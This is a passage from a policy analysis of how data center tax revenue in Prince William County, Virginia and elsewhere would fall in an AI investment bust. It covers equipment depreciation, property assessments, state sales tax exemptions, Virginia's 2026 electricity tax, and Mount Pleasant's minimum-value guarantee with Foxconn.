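| 2024 | $144.2 million | $123.9 million | $23.2 million | $2.5 million | $293.7 million |
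| 2025 | $221.8 million | $218.1 million | $23.3 million | $2.7 million | $465.9 million |

### How the tax on a server shrinks

Prince William County taxes computers on 50 percent of their price in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third, 10 percent in the fourth and 5 percent each year after that, according to its guide for business owners, *Business Tangible Property Tax*. At the current rate of $4.50 per $100, the tax on a $100,000 server would be $2,250 in the first year, then $1,575, $900, $450 and $225. The county would collect $5,400 over five years, 71 percent of it in the first two.

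Suppose companies buy the same value of servers every year and keep each one for five years. The county then always has five generations of machines to tax, valued at 50, 35, 20, 10 and 5 percent of their purchase price, for a total of 120 percent of one year's purchases. If the companies buy nothing for a year and keep the old machines running, each generation moves down one step, except the oldest, which stays at 5 percent, and the total drops to 75 percent. After a second year it is 45 percent, and after a third, 30 percent.

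Server purchases in Prince William have been growing, so the table also shows a fleet for which purchases rose 50 percent a year before the freeze.

| Years without purchases | Receipts after equal yearly purchases | Receipts after purchases growing by half | Same receipts, compared with continued growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 62.5 | 64 | 43 |
| Two | 37.5 | 36 | 16 |
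| Three | 25 | 21 | 6 |

The two fleets lose value at almost the same speed. The first drop is 37.5 percent for the fleet with equal purchases and 36 percent for the one with growing purchases. But a county that had budgeted for another year of growth would receive 57 percent less than it expected.

If a county's server purchases had been equal each year, a partial cut would reduce receipts in proportion to its size. For example, if companies cut annual purchases by 40 percent and kept them there, receipts would be down 15 percent in the first year and 25 percent by the second. If purchases had been growing fast and then stayed at their latest level, receipts would still rise by about 21 percent the next year, because the newest generation of servers would replace a much smaller old one. In that case, purchases would have to drop by more than a third before receipts fell in the first year.

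### Checking the model against the county's totals

On their 2025 tax returns, data center companies reported equipment that had cost $21.1 billion, with a taxable value of $5.9 billion, or 28 percent of the cost. That share falls between the model's 24 percent for equal purchases and 33 percent for purchases growing by half. The $5.9 billion includes about $0.63 billion of furniture and other equipment. The remaining $5.26 billion, taxed at the 2025 rate of $4.15, produces the $218.1 million the county collected on computers.

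The year-to-year change also fits. Data center computers had a taxable value of about $3.35 billion in 2024. Without new purchases, that would have fallen to about $2.1 billion, so companies must have bought roughly $6.2 billion of machines to bring the total to $5.26 billion the next year. The reported cost of all equipment rose by $5.4 billion. The difference, a little under $1 billion, would be machines that companies retired.

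On the 2025 figures, one year without purchases would therefore cost the county about $78 million in tax on computers.

Prince William County's forecast of equipment tax receipts looks cautious after several years of growth above 20 percent, but it still depends on companies continuing to buy servers. *Revenues*, a chapter of the county's fiscal 2027 budget, projects that the tax will bring in $334.7 million from all businesses that year and then grow by 2 to 4 percent a year, to $374.7 million in fiscal 2031. If about $59 million of the fiscal 2027 total comes from other businesses and from data centers' furniture, as in 2025, the rest requires about $6.1 billion of taxable computers. Companies would have to buy about $5 billion of new machines in the county every year just to keep that value level.

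Earlier forecasts left more room for error. Prince William County's *Estimate of General Revenue Adopted FY 2026-2030* (2025) forecast $218 million of equipment tax in fiscal 2026 and $220 million in fiscal 2027. Equipment tax for fiscal 2026 came to about $277.5 million. The new forecast for fiscal 2027 is about 50 percent above the old one, so a freeze on server purchases would now cut into money that the county already plans to spend.

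### When the first smaller payment would arrive

The county taxes equipment located there on January 1. Companies file their returns by April 15, and the county collects the tax on October 5. If companies stopped buying in January 2027, the 2027 bills would still include everything they bought in 2026. The first smaller bills would be due in October 2028, 21 months after the freeze began and a few months into fiscal 2029. Officials would see the drop coming in spring 2028, when the returns arrived.

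Removing machines would cut receipts more abruptly, because Virginia counties do not charge the tax for part of a year. In neighboring Fairfax, a company owes nothing for the year on equipment that is outside the county on January 1, according to Fairfax County's *Business Tangible Property Tax Filing Due May 3* (2021). Prince William gives no refund when a business closes. A company that emptied its building in December 2027 would owe no equipment tax for 2028, while one that waited until mid-January would owe the full year's tax.

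### Other counties' schedules

Loudoun changed its schedule for taxing data center computers in 2026. It had taxed them on 50 percent of their price in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that. It now taxes them on 60, 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent over the first five years, and 5 percent after that, according to the tax consultancy DMA. Virginia requires counties to tax equipment at fair market value, and Loudoun based the change on a consultant's comparison of its schedule with market values and other localities' schedules, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

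The change brings in more money while companies are buying servers. It also puts more of the taxable value in the newest machines. The two latest generations now account for 66 percent of the value of a five-year fleet, up from 60 percent.

Some smaller counties have flatter schedules. Rural Fauquier County used 55, 45, 35 and then 25 percent in 2023. King George County's *2026 Personal Property Depreciation Schedule* starts business equipment at 30 percent and lowers the percentage by 5 points a year until it reaches 10. The table applies each schedule to a five-year fleet with equal yearly purchases, on the assumption that older machines stay in service at the last percentage.

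| County | Taxable value of the fleet, as a share of one year's purchases | Fall after one year without purchases | Fall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William | 120% | 38% | 63% |
| Loudoun (2026) | 160% | 34% | 59% |
| Fauquier (2023) | 185% | 16% | 27% |
| King George (2026) | 100% | 20% | 35% |

The flatter schedules would protect a county less than the table suggests. An owner who still pays tax on 25 percent of the original price of a nearly worthless server can scrap it or ask for a lower value. Virginia assessors must take technological obsolescence into account on request, according to the code text in LegiScan's *VA HB828* (2018). In a dispute that reached Virginia's Supreme Court in 1993, a taxpayer proved its case against Fairfax County's percentages for computers, even though the county had applied them uniformly, according to VALTA's *Assessment of Business Personal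 Property Handout*. In a bust, companies would probably sell many used servers at low prices, which would give owners in any county evidence for such claims.

### Do longer refresh cycles make the tax more stable?

Prince William County argues that its receipts are becoming more predictable. Operators used to replace servers every three or four years and now keep them for five or six, so the county expects "fewer abrupt fluctuations" in taxable value. In its previous report, the *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report 2024*, the county said only that slower replacement "can lead to" a more predictable tax base.

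Keeping old servers longer would replace little of the tax lost when companies stop buying new ones. A server in its fifth year or later is taxed on 5 percent of its purchase price, so keeping servers that originally cost $1 billion for another year adds only $2.25 million in tax. Buying $1 billion of new servers adds $22.5 million. If companies replace servers every four to six years, around 70 percent of the taxable value is in machines bought in the last two years.

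The next table shows $1 billion of equipment under three refresh cycles, with equal purchases each year and the current rate of $4.50.

| Refresh cycle | Yearly tax | Fall after one year without purchases | Fall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $19.1 million | 35% | 65% |
| 4 years | $12.9 million | 39% | 65% |
| 6 years | $9.4 million | 36% | 60% |

Lengthening the cycle from four years to six cuts the county's yearly tax receipts on the same equipment by more than a quarter, but it hardly changes how fast receipts would fall if companies stopped buying servers.

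The county's data center equipment was newer on average in 2025 than in 2024. Its taxable value per square foot held steady, at $489 in 2024 and $487 in 2025, while its original cost per square foot fell from $1,928 to $1,746. Taxable value therefore rose from 25 to 28 percent of original cost, which can happen under the county's depreciation schedule only if the equipment is newer on average. The county instead concludes from these figures that older, expensive machines are holding up the value.

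AI chips complicate the county's argument further. The county notes that operators replace graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, more often than the servers around them. A billion dollars of chips replaced every two years would yield about twice as much tax as the same amount of equipment replaced every six years. The county would also lose twice as many dollars in the first year of a freeze, $6.8 million instead of $3.4 million. In the same report, the county warns that concentration in this equipment makes its revenue more volatile.

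Loudoun's 2021 shortfall is a small example, caused partly by operators keeping their servers longer. Buddy Rizer told Data Center Dynamics that growth was "only" 19 percent that year, after years of 35 percent growth.

### How the county would revalue buildings and land

Real property tax receipts would fall more slowly, and the county could not use a fixed schedule to predict the decline. In 2025, finished data centers accounted for $16.5 billion of the assessed value, vacant land and substations for $5.4 billion, and buildings under construction for $0.9 billion.

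Prince William County reassesses every property each January 1, using sales and rents from the year before, and collects the tax in July and December, according to its *Real Estate Assessments Office 2025 Annual Report* (2025). A fall in prices during 2027 would therefore reduce the bills due in July and December 2028. Loudoun also reassesses on January 1 but collects its first installment in June, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County real estate assessments available online*, so part of its loss would arrive before the fiscal year ended.

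The county values the building shell and the land under it using market rents and vacancy rates, so the value of a fully leased building could fall because other buildings in the county were empty.

Counties must value power and cooling equipment at cost less depreciation, whatever income it generates, so its assessed value follows construction costs. Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026) restates this rule. Prince William County includes a developer's profit in the cost. On its face, the rule should slow the fall in tax receipts during a bust, because replacement costs usually drop less than rents.

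Owners could contest it, though. Prince William's definition of depreciation includes economic obsolescence, a loss of value caused by something outside the property, and the county gives heavy traffic as an example. An owner with half-empty halls could argue that a collapse in demand also counts, and a large part of the tax on finished sites would depend on whether that argument succeeded.

Data center real estate appreciated 23.7 percent in 2024 and 27 percent in 2025, mostly because of higher land prices, construction costs and developers' profits. If values returned to where they were at the start of 2024, they would drop by about 36 percent.

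Vacant land is the least secure part, since its price depends on demand to build there. For 2025 the county set a base value of $2.31 million an acre, and sales that year ranged from that figure to $3.82 million. After adjusting for zoning and other features, the county valued vacant data center land at an average of about $1.3 million an acre, up from $0.7 million in 2024. At the fiscal 2026 rate of $0.906 per $100, all this land and the substations would have yielded about $49 million in tax.

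The Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres, shows how much judgment goes into these values. In 2024 the county valued land there at $1.5 million an acre. It then halved that figure because of lawsuits against the rezoning, took 35 percent off the remainder because the sites were not ready for building, and took off another 10 percent because so much data center land was available. This left $438,750 an acre, according to Bristow Beat's *Pageland Lane Residents' Property Taxes Plummet Following Rezoning*. The county valued land set aside as open space at only $2,600 an acre. Before the rezoning, two of the owners' house lots had land values of roughly $30,000 and $44,000 an acre.

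In March 2026 Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld a ruling that voided the rezoning, as Andrews reported in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (2026). The county decided not to appeal, but the developers still could, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). If the ruling stands, there is little reason to value that land as a data center site.

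In a national contraction, evidence on land prices would probably arrive late. Owners who did not have to sell would wait, so assessors would have few new sales to work from. Some assessed values would stay high until a developer in trouble sold a site cheaply or an owner appealed.

An owner can ask the assessments office to review a property's assessed value, or appeal directly to the Circuit Court or the Board of Equalization, a panel of eight county taxpayers that charges no fee. Lawsuits have been rare. Owners took two cases to court over tax year 2024, and five were pending in mid-2025. Some landowners who want to sell to the Digital Gateway's developers have sued over their higher tax bills, but Potomac Local reported that they had a setback in court.

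The county allows $20 million a year for reductions in real estate tax after billing, mostly from appeals. If appeals cut the 2025 value of data centers, $22.1 billion, by an average of 20 percent, the county would lose about $40 million a year. Appeals can take time, so the county might also have to refund money it had already spent.

### How much Prince William could lose

The table combines the taxes into a rough timetable of how Prince William's 2025 receipts, excluding fees, would fall. It assumes that computer purchases had grown by half each year and then stopped, and that the county's tax rates do not change. Other business equipment loses value more slowly, from 85 percent of its price to 10 percent over nine years. For real property, the table assumes that vacant land loses a quarter of its value in the first year and half by the second, while buildings hold their value at first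 and are then down 10 percent and 20 percent. These real property figures are guesses, but the 27 percent fall they produce is smaller than the fall from a return to early-2024 values.

| Tax | 2025 receipts | First lower bills | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $218 million | $140 million | $79 million | $46 million |
| Other business equipment | $23 million | $19 million | $15 million | $12 million |
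| Real property | $222 million | $208 million | $178 million | $162 million |
| Total | $463 million | $367 million | $273 million | $219 million |
| Change from 2025 | | −21% | −41% | −53% |

The first year's loss of $96 million would equal 5.5 percent of the county's forecast general revenue for fiscal 2026, and the third year's loss of $244 million would equal 14 percent. The county passes 57 percent of that revenue to its schools, so the schools would lose about $55 million in the first year and $139 million in the third.

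New buildings could soften the fall. At the end of 2025 the county had 17 data centers under construction, with about 563 megawatts planned. Finished sites where the power and cooling equipment counts as real estate are assessed at about $10.5 million per megawatt. If companies completed all 17 buildings at similar values, they would add about $5 billion to the tax base. For fiscal 2027 the county lowered its real property rate from $0.906 to $0.865 per $100, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. At that rate the new buildings would bring in more than $40 million a year. The gain would be much smaller if companies also halted construction, or if tenants equipped the buildings themselves and then left them empty.

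### How much a higher tax rate could recover

Prince William has raised its tax rate on computers every year since 2019, from $1.25 per $100 to $1.35, $1.50, $1.65, $2.15, $3.70, $4.15 and now $4.50. It had set a low rate to attract the internet company AOL, according to Data Center Knowledge's *N. Virginia’s Prince William County Approves Data Center Tax Hike*. The increases explain a large part of the boom in receipts. Between 2019 and 2025, the tax rate and the taxable value of data center computers each a little more than tripled. At the 2019 rate, the county would have collected about $66 million on those computers in 2025 instead of $218 million.

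Even Prince William County can misjudge how much a tax increase will raise. Its budget director expected the increase from $3.70 to $4.15 to bring in $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers*. The county later put the gain at about $24 million because companies had more equipment than it expected. In a contraction, the county would overestimate the revenue instead.

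The county can raise the tax rate quickly. Supervisors set the rate in April, and it applies to equipment that was in the county on January 1, so companies cannot avoid the first higher bill by moving their machines.

But to keep receipts from computers level as the tax base shrank, the county would have to raise the rate to about $7 per $100 after one year without purchases, $12.40 after two and $21.50 after three. At $12.40, the tax on a new server in its first year would be 6.2 percent of its price, compared with 2.25 percent now. Companies accepted the earlier increases while they were competing for space and power in Northern Virginia. If buildings elsewhere were empty, they could install their next servers in a cheaper county.

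Supervisors could raise the real property rate instead, which would spread the cost to homeowners and other businesses. One cent on that rate brought in about $11 million in fiscal 2026 and cost the average homeowner about $57. Replacing the first year's loss of $96 million would take an increase of almost 9 cents, or about $500 for the average homeowner. Replacing the third year's loss would take about 22 cents, or about $1,260.

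## What do state and local tax breaks change in a bust?

Prince William County already collects revenue from data centers, and it could lose half of that within three years. A county that waived the same taxes has little current revenue to lose. It would lose money later if it never received the taxes it expected after the waiver, and it would still have to maintain the roads and pipes it built for the site.

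A state and a county often make opposite choices about taxing data centers, so a bust can affect their budgets very differently. In 2008 Virginia created its first sales tax exemption for data centers to help Mecklenburg, a rural county that had struggled with unemployment, and Microsoft arrived two years later. Microsoft's taxes now supply about a quarter of the county's budget, according to Cardinal News (2026), and have helped the county build a new high school and lower its property tax rate. If Microsoft stopped replacing its servers there, the county would have to cut spending or raise taxes. The state would lose very little revenue because it does not tax those purchases.

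### A ten-year abatement

Suppose a county attracts the $1 billion site from the earlier example by waiving all property tax for ten years. It also borrows $20 million at 4 percent interest for a road and a water main, and repays about $1.5 million a year for 20 years. At Prince William's rates, the county can expect $15.5 million in property tax in year 11, but only if the operator has just installed $500 million of new servers.

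| What the operator did | Servers in year 11 | Equipment tax | Real property tax | Total in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced all servers after years 5 and 10 | New | $11.25 million | $4.25 million | $15.5 million |
| Replaced them only after year 5 | In their sixth tax year | $1.1 million | $4.25 million | $5.4 million |
| Left after year 8, halving the property's value | None | None | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |

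A county that charged the full tax from the start would have collected $96.5 million in the first ten years if the operator stayed, and about $89 million if it left after year 8. The county with the abatement would have collected nothing and paid almost $15 million on its loan. If the site then stood empty, most of the remaining tax would go to the lender.

The abatement covers two generations of servers and ends when the operator has to decide whether to buy a third. Many leases for AI sites now run only four to six years, so a tenant could move out before the county has taxed any of its machines. The county can reclaim the waived tax only if the agreement requires the company to repay it.

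The abatement has one advantage in a bust, which is that the county never had the money and so did not hire teachers or cut tax rates because of it. The county becomes vulnerable as year 11 approaches and officials start to plan around the new revenue, as Stafford County has done with revenue from its unfinished campuses. If the company would not have come without the abatement, the county gave up nothing by granting it and risked only what it spent on the road and pipes.

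### What state exemptions cost

States give up more tax revenue than counties do, and they have repeatedly underestimated how much. Virginia officials estimated that the state's 2008 exemption would cost up to $1.54 million. In 2009 Apple chose North Carolina for a $1 billion data center, and the next year Virginia extended the exemption to the whole state and to chillers and backup equipment. Officials expected the wider exemption to cost $2.8 million in fiscal 2012, but they based that estimate on a single project and cautioned that they could not predict the cost in later years.

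The cost of Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers had reached about $1.6 billion by fiscal 2025, according to the state comptroller. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts it at $1.94 billion, on $33.2 billion of exempt purchases. That total includes the regional and local shares of the tax, which may explain the difference. It also relies on company-reported figures that the state did not check.

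Georgia gave up $474 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2025, according to a review for the state auditor reported by Capitol Beat. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies, lists Georgia, Virginia and Texas among the states that report losing $1 billion or more a year, according to News From The States. The two Georgia figures may cover different years or taxes. Texas raised its projected loss for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Another 14 states, including Indiana and North Carolina, disclose no figure, so their residents cannot tell how much tax revenue the boom has cost.

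Some of this money comes back through taxes on the activity the exemption attracts. In November 2026, JLARC's staff estimated that Virginia's state government recovered 22 cents of each dollar it waived (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). JLARC's 2024 report had estimated 48 cents. The new estimate compares average annual savings of $811.5 million in fiscal 2021 to 2025 with $179.4 million in state taxes, and excludes local taxes.

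With local taxes included, the Department of Taxation expects the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 to produce $5.35 billion in taxes over five years, more than the $3.23 billion in waived sales tax. Cities and counties would receive $3.63 billion of that revenue and the state only $1.72 billion. So the state bears most of the cost of the exemption, and a few data center counties receive most of the benefit.

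### How a state's budget would react

The cost of a sales tax exemption automatically falls when companies buy less. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) shows this on a small scale. It estimates that the exemption's cost to Virginia rose from $3 million in fiscal 2010 to $93 million in 2015, during a wave of new investment, and was $86.5 million in 2018. If exempt purchases fell by half from their 2025 level, the cost would fall by nearly $1 billion.

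But the state would have no extra money to spend, because it was not collecting the exempted tax. It would lose some revenue, mainly income and sales taxes from people who build data centers. Construction supports about 59,000 of the 74,000 Virginia jobs that JLARC attributes to the industry. JLARC's staff credits the exemption with a five-year average of $179.4 million a year in state taxes, about half a percent of yearly spending under the $76 billion two-year plan that a Virginia Senate committee proposed in June 2026. The share is probably higher now because activity has grown since the five-year period began, but it is still far smaller than the 5.5 percent of general revenue that Prince William would lose in the first year of lower bills.

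A state without an exemption would be much more vulnerable to a bust. Virginia's own 4.3 percent tax on $33.2 billion of purchases would have raised about $1.4 billion, or almost 4 percent of yearly spending under the same plan. That revenue would stop as soon as companies stopped buying, while a county would keep taxing the machines already installed. So a state that ended its exemption late in the boom and spent the new revenue on salaries would be more exposed to a freeze on purchases than before.

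### Do tax breaks decide where companies build?

If a company would have come anyway, the government gained nothing by waiving its taxes. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill 2026), a draft paper by an intern at the American Institute for Economic Research, summarizes a 2018 review by the economist Timothy Bartik of 34 estimates for business incentives in general. Incentives changed roughly 2 to 25 percent of companies' location decisions, with a central estimate of about 12 percent. On that evidence, most of the money goes to companies that would have made the same choice without it.

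Virginia uses a much higher number for data centers, 90 percent, which also comes from Bartik's work. JLARC calculated in 2019 that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the operating costs of the data centers using it over 20 years. On a scale Bartik developed from incentives across the country, a break that large could account for up to 90 percent of those data centers' activity. JLARC did not measure any company's decision, and its calculation ignored other reasons to choose a site. It also found that data centers using the exemption made about 72 percent of announced investment, so some companies invested in Virginia without it.

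Georgia's evaluators, by contrast, estimate that the state's exemption caused 30 percent of data center construction and that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts. An earlier study, from 2022, had assumed that the exemption caused 90 percent of the state's data center activity.

Whether Virginia's exemption pays for itself depends on which of these numbers applies. Assuming that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, the Department of Taxation calculates that it left state and local governments about $1.25 billion better off on the investments of 2024 and 2025. With the same method and revenue figures, governments break even if the share is about 75 percent. At Georgia's 30 percent, they would have collected about $3.9 billion more without the exemption, provided that companies still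 bought as much equipment after paying tax on it.

The industry replies that general studies of incentives don't account for how often data centers buy equipment, whereas a factory may keep a machine for decades. The $5 billion data center in the Tax Foundation estimate that Hong cites could owe more than $53 million in sales tax every year at Virginia's lowest rate. On the $1 billion site, the tax would be $37.1 million at the start and $26.5 million each time the company replaced the servers. With three replacements, the total over 20 years would be almost $117 million, more than the company paid for the land.

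Every data center representative who spoke to JLARC in 2019 said that the sales tax exemption decided the choice between sites with similar costs. Their companies benefit from the exemption, but the claim is plausible, since 38 states either exempt the equipment or have no sales tax, and all of Virginia's neighbors offer a break. JLARC also observes that California and northern New Jersey, the only primary markets in states that tax these purchases, are smaller than their locations would suggest. High land and power costs could be part of the reason.

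Evidence from Northern Virginia points the other way. Over the same 20 years, Prince William's equipment tax on the site's servers would come to $108 million, almost as much as the waived sales tax. Companies kept building in the county as it raised the rate from $1.25 to $4.50. Being close to customers and fiber networks was apparently worth the higher tax, though companies might have resisted paying the sales tax as well.

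Another argument for the exemption does not depend on location. Sales tax is meant to fall on consumers, and many economists think states should not charge it on equipment businesses use to produce something else. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) defends the exemptions as ordinary tax policy, and Hill takes a similar view but opposes special deals for single companies.

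In a bust, tax breaks would matter less for attracting new sites and more for keeping old ones. A company that could afford to replace servers at only half of its sites would have a reason to skip those where it owed sales tax. Washington State may provide a test, because in July 2026 it ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). Property tax revenue may also be at stake. Data centers in the state's three most urban counties paid more property tax after they were refurbished, and their owners and tenants saved an estimated $42.4 million in sales tax from 2023 to 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026).

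### What schools lose

Schools bear part of the cost of these exemptions, including in places with no data centers. Good Jobs First estimates that Georgia's school districts will give up about $300 million this year, including $35.5 million in Gwinnett, the largest district, and $3.6 million in Newton County (Jacobson 2026, *Georgia's data center building boom comes with a cost for schools*). The group also estimates a combined $645 million in lost local sales taxes, some of which pay for school buildings.

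These estimates come from a critic of the subsidies, and they count tax on purchases that might not have happened in Georgia without them. If 70 percent of the activity would have come anyway, the $300 million falls to about $210 million. The group expects the Cobb County district to lose about $18 million, but a district spokesperson said it had seen no effect from data centers. A district might not notice such a loss, because it consists of state aid and sales tax that the district never received.

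Good Jobs First calculates that about $267 million of the sales tax Virginia waived in fiscal 2024 would have gone to schools. That is not much more than the "well over $200 million" that Prince William's school board alone expected from data centers in its operating budget. Districts across the state share the loss from the exemption, but only the few that host data centers gain the property tax. A fall in server purchases would reduce the amount of sales tax waived without giving schools any more money, and the host districts would have to make cuts as their property tax revenue fell.

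If data centers lost value, Georgia school districts might not be able to make up the lost revenue from other property owners, because a 2026 state law limits how much property tax they can collect. Property tax is the largest source of school funding in the state, according to Daniel Kanso of the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank.

### States change course in 2026

A dispute over Virginia's data center tax exemption nearly left the state without a budget in 2026. The Senate's finance committee approved a plan to end the exemption on January 1, and the industry warned that this could halt investment, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The House wanted to keep the exemption, and the regular session ended without an agreement.

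On June 16 the Senate committee offered to keep the exemption and instead charge data centers a yearly fee on their diesel generators. The fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt would have raised $582 million in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Six days later, both chambers passed a budget that kept the exemption and taxed data centers' electricity. Governor Abigail Spanberger said it would ensure that the industry "pays its fair share", Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reported.

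Virginia charges data center operators $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they use from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028 (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The state can collect no more than $600 million a year from the tax (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026), which is less than a third of what companies said they saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025.

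The compromise may not last. Some senators have promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption (Andrews, 2026, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*). The legislature also told a joint subcommittee to study the exemption and recommend ways for the state to collect money directly from the industry. The subcommittee's report is due by December 15, 2026, in time for the 2027 session (Virginia House Appropriations Committee, *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*).

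Other states are reconsidering their tax breaks too. Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption. In a presentation for Oregon, Harpel (2026) also lists Arizona and Illinois among the states suspending incentives, and Pennsylvania and Utah among those adding conditions. North Carolina is looking at phasing out or revising its exemption. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending his state's exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group.

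States are withdrawing these tax breaks while companies are competing for sites and have little choice but to accept it. If demand collapsed, states with empty buildings might offer the breaks again, and companies could bargain for better terms than they have now.

### How an electricity tax behaves in a bust

A tax on electricity depends on how much the servers run, whatever their age or price. If an operator stopped buying servers but kept the old ones busy, its electricity tax would barely change.

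Suppose the operator of the $1 billion site buys $100 million of servers a year and keeps them for five years. Prince William assesses finished sites at an average of $10.5 million per megawatt, so the site's real property would correspond to about 48 megawatts. The table compares three taxes, in millions of dollars a year, assuming the site draws that much power around the clock. Virginia does not currently collect the first.

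| Tax | Before the freeze | After one year without purchases | After two years | After three years | Site empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sales tax on servers, without an exemption | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| County equipment tax | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| State electricity tax | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

Revenue from the electricity tax is the steadiest of the three until operators switch machines off. It then falls at once, because the state charges the tax monthly. The county's equipment tax for that year would still be due. A drop in demand for AI could also reduce electricity tax revenue without any closures, since busy servers use more power than idle ones.

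Virginia's cap could absorb some of that drop. Data centers in the state used about 5,050 megawatts when JLARC reported in 2024. At constant use, that load would bring in about $487 million a year, and reaching the $600 million cap would take about 6,200 megawatts. The budget includes the full $600 million, which would require the industry to have grown by almost a quarter since the report. That is likely given how much was under construction. If the load reached 7,000 megawatts, it could fall by 11 percent before the state lost any revenue.

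The generator fee the Senate proposed would have been even steadier in a bust. Operators would have owed it on installed equipment whether or not the servers ran, and could have avoided it only by removing generators or closing sites.

But steady revenue can still leave a budget gap if the state spends it on permanent programs. Money from the electricity tax is helping to lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians, according to columnist Yancey (2026) in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*. Yancey argues that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built. Unless the legislature renews the tax, it will have to find another way to pay for that help in July 2028, even if the boom continues.

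## What do recent deals say about who bears the loss?

A siting deal is a contract between one company and a local government, unlike a state tax exemption, which applies to every company that qualifies. In a bust, the contract's terms determine how much of the loss the company has to share. The strongest protection for the public is a floor, a minimum yearly payment that the company owes whatever happens to the site. A guarantee makes another company, usually a richer parent, responsible if the signer cannot pay. A clawback makes the company repay earlier tax breaks if it does not keep its promises.

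These terms have barely been tested at data centers. Several of the elected officials, utility staff and others interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) knew of no data center that had ever closed. The best evidence comes from a factory deal in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which went wrong after the village had borrowed money for it.

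### How Mount Pleasant protected itself

In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced a $10 billion plant in Mount Pleasant, a village of about 28,000 people south of Milwaukee, and said it expected to hire 13,000 workers. The village set up a tax increment financing district of 3,921 acres, according to its *Tax Incremental District No. 5*. The village and Racine County then borrowed to acquire the land and build public infrastructure, and planned to repay the debt from the tax on the new buildings.

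Foxconn built much less than it had promised. By the end of 2024 it had invested a little over $700 million and created about 1,200 jobs (Conquest-Ware 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*). Under ordinary tax increment financing, the village of Mount Pleasant would have had to repay its debt with far too little new tax revenue.

But the agreement requires Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 to the end of 2047 as if its campus were worth at least $1.4 billion, however little it builds. According to Racine County, the local governments chose that value because the tax on it would cover their debt payments. Foxconn also put up $60 million in cash for land purchases and gave the village and county a first mortgage on its land. An affiliate guaranteed any remaining gap in the early debt, starting with $135 million in 2018. The village also charges Foxconn a special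 assessment of about $7.3 million a year until 2039, which repays the county's bonds for the land.

### What the guarantee paid

Shortly before the floor took effect, the property was valued at roughly $550 million for tax purposes, according to BizTimes, or 39 percent of the guaranteed value. Foxconn has made up the difference in tax every year so far, paying $14.3 million for tax year 2023 and $15 million for 2024 on top of its ordinary property tax.

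If the property was still worth $550 million in 2023, the first payment covered a shortfall of $850 million, which implies a tax rate of about $1.68 per $100 of property value. At that rate, Foxconn's total bill under the floor was about $23.5 million, of which only about $9 million was tax on property that existed. Without the floor, the village would have collected about 40 percent of the money it was counting on to repay its debt.

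The missing $14 million to $15 million a year would have been more than $500 per resident. Wisconsin had made a "moral obligation" pledge, which is not legally binding, to help with 40 percent of the local debt. Even if the state had kept that pledge, the village and county would have had to cover much of the shortfall with higher taxes or spending cuts.

The floor worked because Foxconn could easily afford it. Fortune (2022) put the company's yearly bill at about $36 million, or 0.02 percent of its revenue, but some experts doubted that Foxconn would keep paying. The village planned to take Foxconn's land and buildings if it defaulted. The tax office then valued them at more than $520 million, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Answers to Submitted Public Questions* (2022), but a half-used factory campus might have sold for much less.

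Public officials also avoided some losses by paying only after Foxconn delivered results, so they had no money to claw back if it fell short. The village had promised Foxconn a $100 million grant if it met job targets, and Foxconn lost its claim to the money after the state replaced the contract that set those targets. Wisconsin checked Foxconn's hiring and investment before it awarded tax credits. In 2021 the company qualified for nearly $30 million in credits, based on 579 jobs and $266 million of investment.

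### What changed when Microsoft arrived

In March 2023 the village agreed to sell Microsoft 315 acres that it had pledged to Foxconn. Foxconn gave up its rights to the land and was to receive the sale price, less costs, as partial repayment of its $60 million, so the sale did little to reduce the village's debt. Foxconn still owed its yearly minimum.

Later that year Microsoft asked for more land and guaranteed that its sites would have an assessed value of at least $1.4 billion by 2028, separate from Foxconn's guarantee, according to the Racine County Economic Development Corporation (2023). It asked for no new infrastructure, public borrowing or extra incentives. The local governments can buy the land back if Microsoft does not build by agreed dates.

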